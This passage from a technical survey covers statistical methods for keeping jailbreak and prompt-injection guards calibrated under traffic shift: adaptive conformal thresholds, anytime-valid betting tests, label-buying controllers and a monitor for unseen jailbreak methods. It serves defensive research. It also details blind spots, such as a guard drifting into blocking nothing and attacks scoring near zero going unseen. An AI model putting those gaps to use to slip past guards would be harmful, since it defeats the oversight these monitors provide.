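Precision here is the share of answered requests that the system sorted correctly. Exact weights brought precision back above the 90% target, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, it answered more requests but missed the target. A guard needs this correction to guarantee precision, but not to guarantee its two error rates.

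### Adjusting the threshold after every decision

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how traffic changes. It does need to know after each decision whether it was a mistake. To control false positives, the operator replaces the fixed target α in the split-conformal rule with a working level α_t and updates it after each benign input:

α_next = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

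Here err_t is 1 if the system blocked the input and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. A false positive lowers the working level, which raises the blocking threshold. Each benign input that gets through lowers the threshold slightly.

Adding up the updates over T benign inputs gives

average false positive rate = α + (α_start − α_end) / (γT).

Once the working level reaches zero, the system blocks nothing and so can't make another false positive. The level therefore can't fall below −γ, and after T benign inputs the average false positive rate can exceed α by at most (α_start + γ) / (γT). With α and α_start at 1% and γ = 0.005, the excess after 1,000 benign inputs is at most 0.3 percentage points, whatever the traffic.

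The method can meet this limit by switching the guard off. With the same settings and 1,000 calibration examples, each false positive lowers the working level by 0.00495, while each benign input that gets through raises it by only 0.00005. Two false positives in a row reduce the level from 0.01 to 0.0001, which is too low for the conformal rule to block anything. The system then allows every attack until 18 benign inputs have passed. If the next benign input is a false positive, the system blocks nothing until about 99 more benign inputs have passed.

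The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate in any particular hour or for any particular group of users. A system that blocks none of 9,000 benign requests and then 10% of the next 1,000 has an average rate of 1%. A smaller γ makes the threshold steadier but slower to respond to a shift.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension called rolling risk control, which allows any loss between 0 and 1. The method requires that moving the threshold in one direction always reduces the loss, which holds for misses and false positives taken separately.

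### Tests that stay valid however often the operator checks

An operator may prefer to keep the threshold fixed until there is evidence that its error rate has exceeded the limit. Checking for this repeatedly with an ordinary test makes a false alarm increasingly likely. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen δ, even if the operator checks after every input.

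Timans and colleagues build such a test from a series of imaginary bets that the error rate is above α. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each labelled input multiplies it by

1 + λ(err − α),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the label. If the error rate has never exceeded α, no betting strategy can expect to make money. Ville's inequality then puts the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ at no more than δ.

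For a 1% limit on false positives and λ = 4, each false positive multiplies the wealth by 4.96, and each benign input that gets through multiplies it by 0.96. With δ = 5%, the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20. Three false positives among the first 30 benign inputs would bring the wealth to about 40, enough to trigger the alarm.

Large increases are easier to detect than small ones. With the best bet for each case, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 5% takes roughly 73 labelled benign inputs to detect, while a rise to 2% takes about 765. A fixed bet loses money while the guard is working well. After 1,000 benign inputs at a true rate of 1%, a bettor using λ = 4 would typically have lost so much that detecting a later rise to 5% would take about 660 inputs instead of 73. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by betting nothing while the observed error rate is below the limit and setting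 the bet size from recent data.

The tests used image classifiers and sensor data from ship engines, not guards. The method kept false alarms within the limit, while a simple running average of errors raised too many. It can monitor many thresholds at once, but the false alarm guarantee applies to each one separately. The guarantee doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold hasn't yet set off an alarm.

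The absence of an alarm does not prove that the guarantee still holds. The test limits false alarms, but a small rise in errors can continue for a long time before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. Priye and colleagues measured this with a different monitor, which labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. When they turned 2.5% of the system's confident correct answers into errors, the monitor detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

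If traffic stays stable, an operator can use incoming labels to improve the threshold. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a method that recalibrates as the labelled set grows and guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that every threshold along the way meets the target. For a 1% false positive target at 95% confidence, the method needs 718 benign examples before it can set a threshold that blocks anything, compared with 299 for a single Clopper–Pearson certificate. At 10,000 examples, it allows an observed false positive rate of 0.63%. These bounds require independent data from one source, or exactly known weights if live traffic comes from another. After an unknown shift, the operator has to start a new calibration set.

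### Buying a few labels

Labelling every request is unrealistic for most services. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, instead propose a system called Drift2Act that buys labels for a random sample of recent inputs. It calculates an upper bound on the current error rate that stays valid under repeated checks:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + safety margin

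If the bound is within the limit, the system keeps running and may make small corrections. Otherwise it hands inputs to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules either retraining or a rollback to an earlier model. Unlabelled signals, such as changes in the model's representations, influence how many labels the system collects. They don't affect the validity of the bound as long as the sample is drawn uniformly at random from the recent window. A sample of blocked or reported requests would not meet this condition.

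Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on three image streams whose labels arrived 50 steps late. The table shows how many times each system exceeded the allowed error rate.

| System | Hospital tissue images | DomainNet | Synthetic stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Drift2Act without the certificate | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The certificate prevented most of the remaining violations but raised the operating cost, for example from 18.7 to 24.6 units on the tissue images. The allowed error rate was 20%, far above what an operator would accept for a guard's false positives. If the model makes no errors on the labeled examples, a single Clopper–Pearson certificate needs 14 labels at 20% and 299 at 1%. Drift2Act's repeated checks need more.

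A bound on the overall error rate barely constrains the miss rate when attacks are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the operator would have to label about 299,000 uniformly sampled requests to find 299 harmful ones.

### Late and missing labels

Lamaakal and colleagues give each label an arrival time and allow for labels that never arrive. For a guard, whether a label arrives often depends on the guard's own decision. Users appeal blocked requests and staff may review them, but nobody has a reason to look at most allowed requests.

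Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the guard misses 20. Staff review every blocked request, and user reports reveal two of the misses. The known harmful requests are then 80 catches and two misses, so the miss rate appears to be 2.4% when it is really 20%. Because 2.4% is below 5%, a system that adjusts its threshold to keep the miss rate at 5% would treat the guard as too strict and raise the threshold. The guard would then miss more attacks and send fewer of them to reviewers.

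False positives are easier to measure. If the guard blocks 1,200 of the 100,000 requests, and 270 of 300 randomly chosen blocked requests turn out to be benign, the guard has blocked about 1,080 benign requests. The estimated false positive rate is 1.08% if almost all traffic is benign and 1.14% if 5% is harmful. The operator therefore needs only a rough estimate of the harmful share, and doesn't need to label any allowed requests.

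To estimate misses, the operator has to review a random sample of allowed requests. In the example, about 1 in 5,000 allowed requests is harmful, so a sample of 5,000 would contain one on average. The operator can divide allowed requests into score bands and review more from the higher bands, as long as the choice within each band is random and the estimate weights each band by its share of traffic. This reduces the number of labels needed if most missed attacks score just below the threshold. It wouldn't have helped much with the prompt-injection detectors described earlier, which gave missed attacks scores near zero.

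When labels arrive two days late, a certificate describes traffic from two days ago, and adaptive conformal inference responds to mistakes made at a threshold that may have changed since. If a shift raises the false positive rate to 30%, the system will block about 300 of the next 1,000 benign inputs before the first of their labels arrives to correct it.

### Detecting a new source of attacks

A monitor can look for new attack methods without waiting for labels on live prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares a stream of attack prompts with several known jailbreak methods, using the protected chatbot's internal representation of each prompt. For each known method, the monitor calculates a conformal p-value, which is low if the new prompt is unusual for that method. It then averages −log p over the last ten prompts, so a high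 average is evidence against that method. The monitor raises an alarm if the lowest average across the known methods stays above a limit for three prompts in a row.

Taking the best match keeps the alarm from going off when attackers switch from one known method to another. Prompts from any known method look unusual compared with the others, so an alarm triggered by a single mismatch would go off constantly.

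Qian and colleagues tested the monitor with eleven jailbreak methods, holding out one at a time and switching to it halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. The monitor detected the new method in 45.8% of streams. It raised no false alarms on 1,835 streams that used a single known method, and it raised alarms on 0.6% of streams that switched between known methods. A version that accumulates evidence from the whole stream detected the new method in 64.8% of streams. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

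They also added the monitor to existing detectors and escalated every prompt after an alarm. Prompt Guard 2 alone intercepted 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded against the chatbot. Adding the ten-prompt monitor raised this to 37.4%, and the cumulative version raised it to 40.0%. The monitors intercepted five or six more of these attacks for every 100 extra prompts they escalated. These figures come from replaying stored prompts and assume that escalation always prevents the harmful response.

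The test streams contained only attacks. In ordinary traffic, harmless prompts would probably match none of the known attack methods either, so an operator would first have to separate suspected attacks from everything else. If the guard does that, the attacks it confidently misses never reach the monitor. An alarm also signals only that the harmful calibration set may lack an attack method now in use, and doesn't restore a bound on misses.

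### What to do until a new certificate is ready

If only the mix of known groups has changed, the operator can switch to the strictest group threshold, which is the highest for limiting false positives and the lowest for limiting misses. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so a limit that holds in every group holds for any mixture, and the operator doesn't need to estimate the new one. As Zhou and Wang's simulation showed, the strictest threshold can greatly increase the other kind of error, and it doesn't cover a new, harder group.

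Escalation can help with new groups, but the operator has to choose what to escalate. If false positives have risen, the system can send blocked requests to a larger guard or a reviewer instead of refusing them. If attacks are getting through with very low scores, the larger guard or reviewer has to check all traffic from the affected source, because scores won't separate the attacks from harmless requests. Reviewers have limited capacity, and escalating 5% of 100,000 daily requests creates 5,000 reviews a day. Rolling back the guard makes sense if a model update caused the problem, but it won't reverse a change in users' behaviour or in the operator's policy.

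A new certificate requires fresh data from after the shift, with at least the minimum numbers of benign and harmful examples given earlier. Sandoval and Topcu's verdict-correction system also needs new labels for each update.

New labels are necessary when the correct answer for the same input has changed. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of their system's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. Reweighting couldn't help, because the density ratio was 1 for every input. When they changed 5% of those answers, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. When they changed 10%, recalibration produced no certificate in any repetition, and the system abstained on every request.
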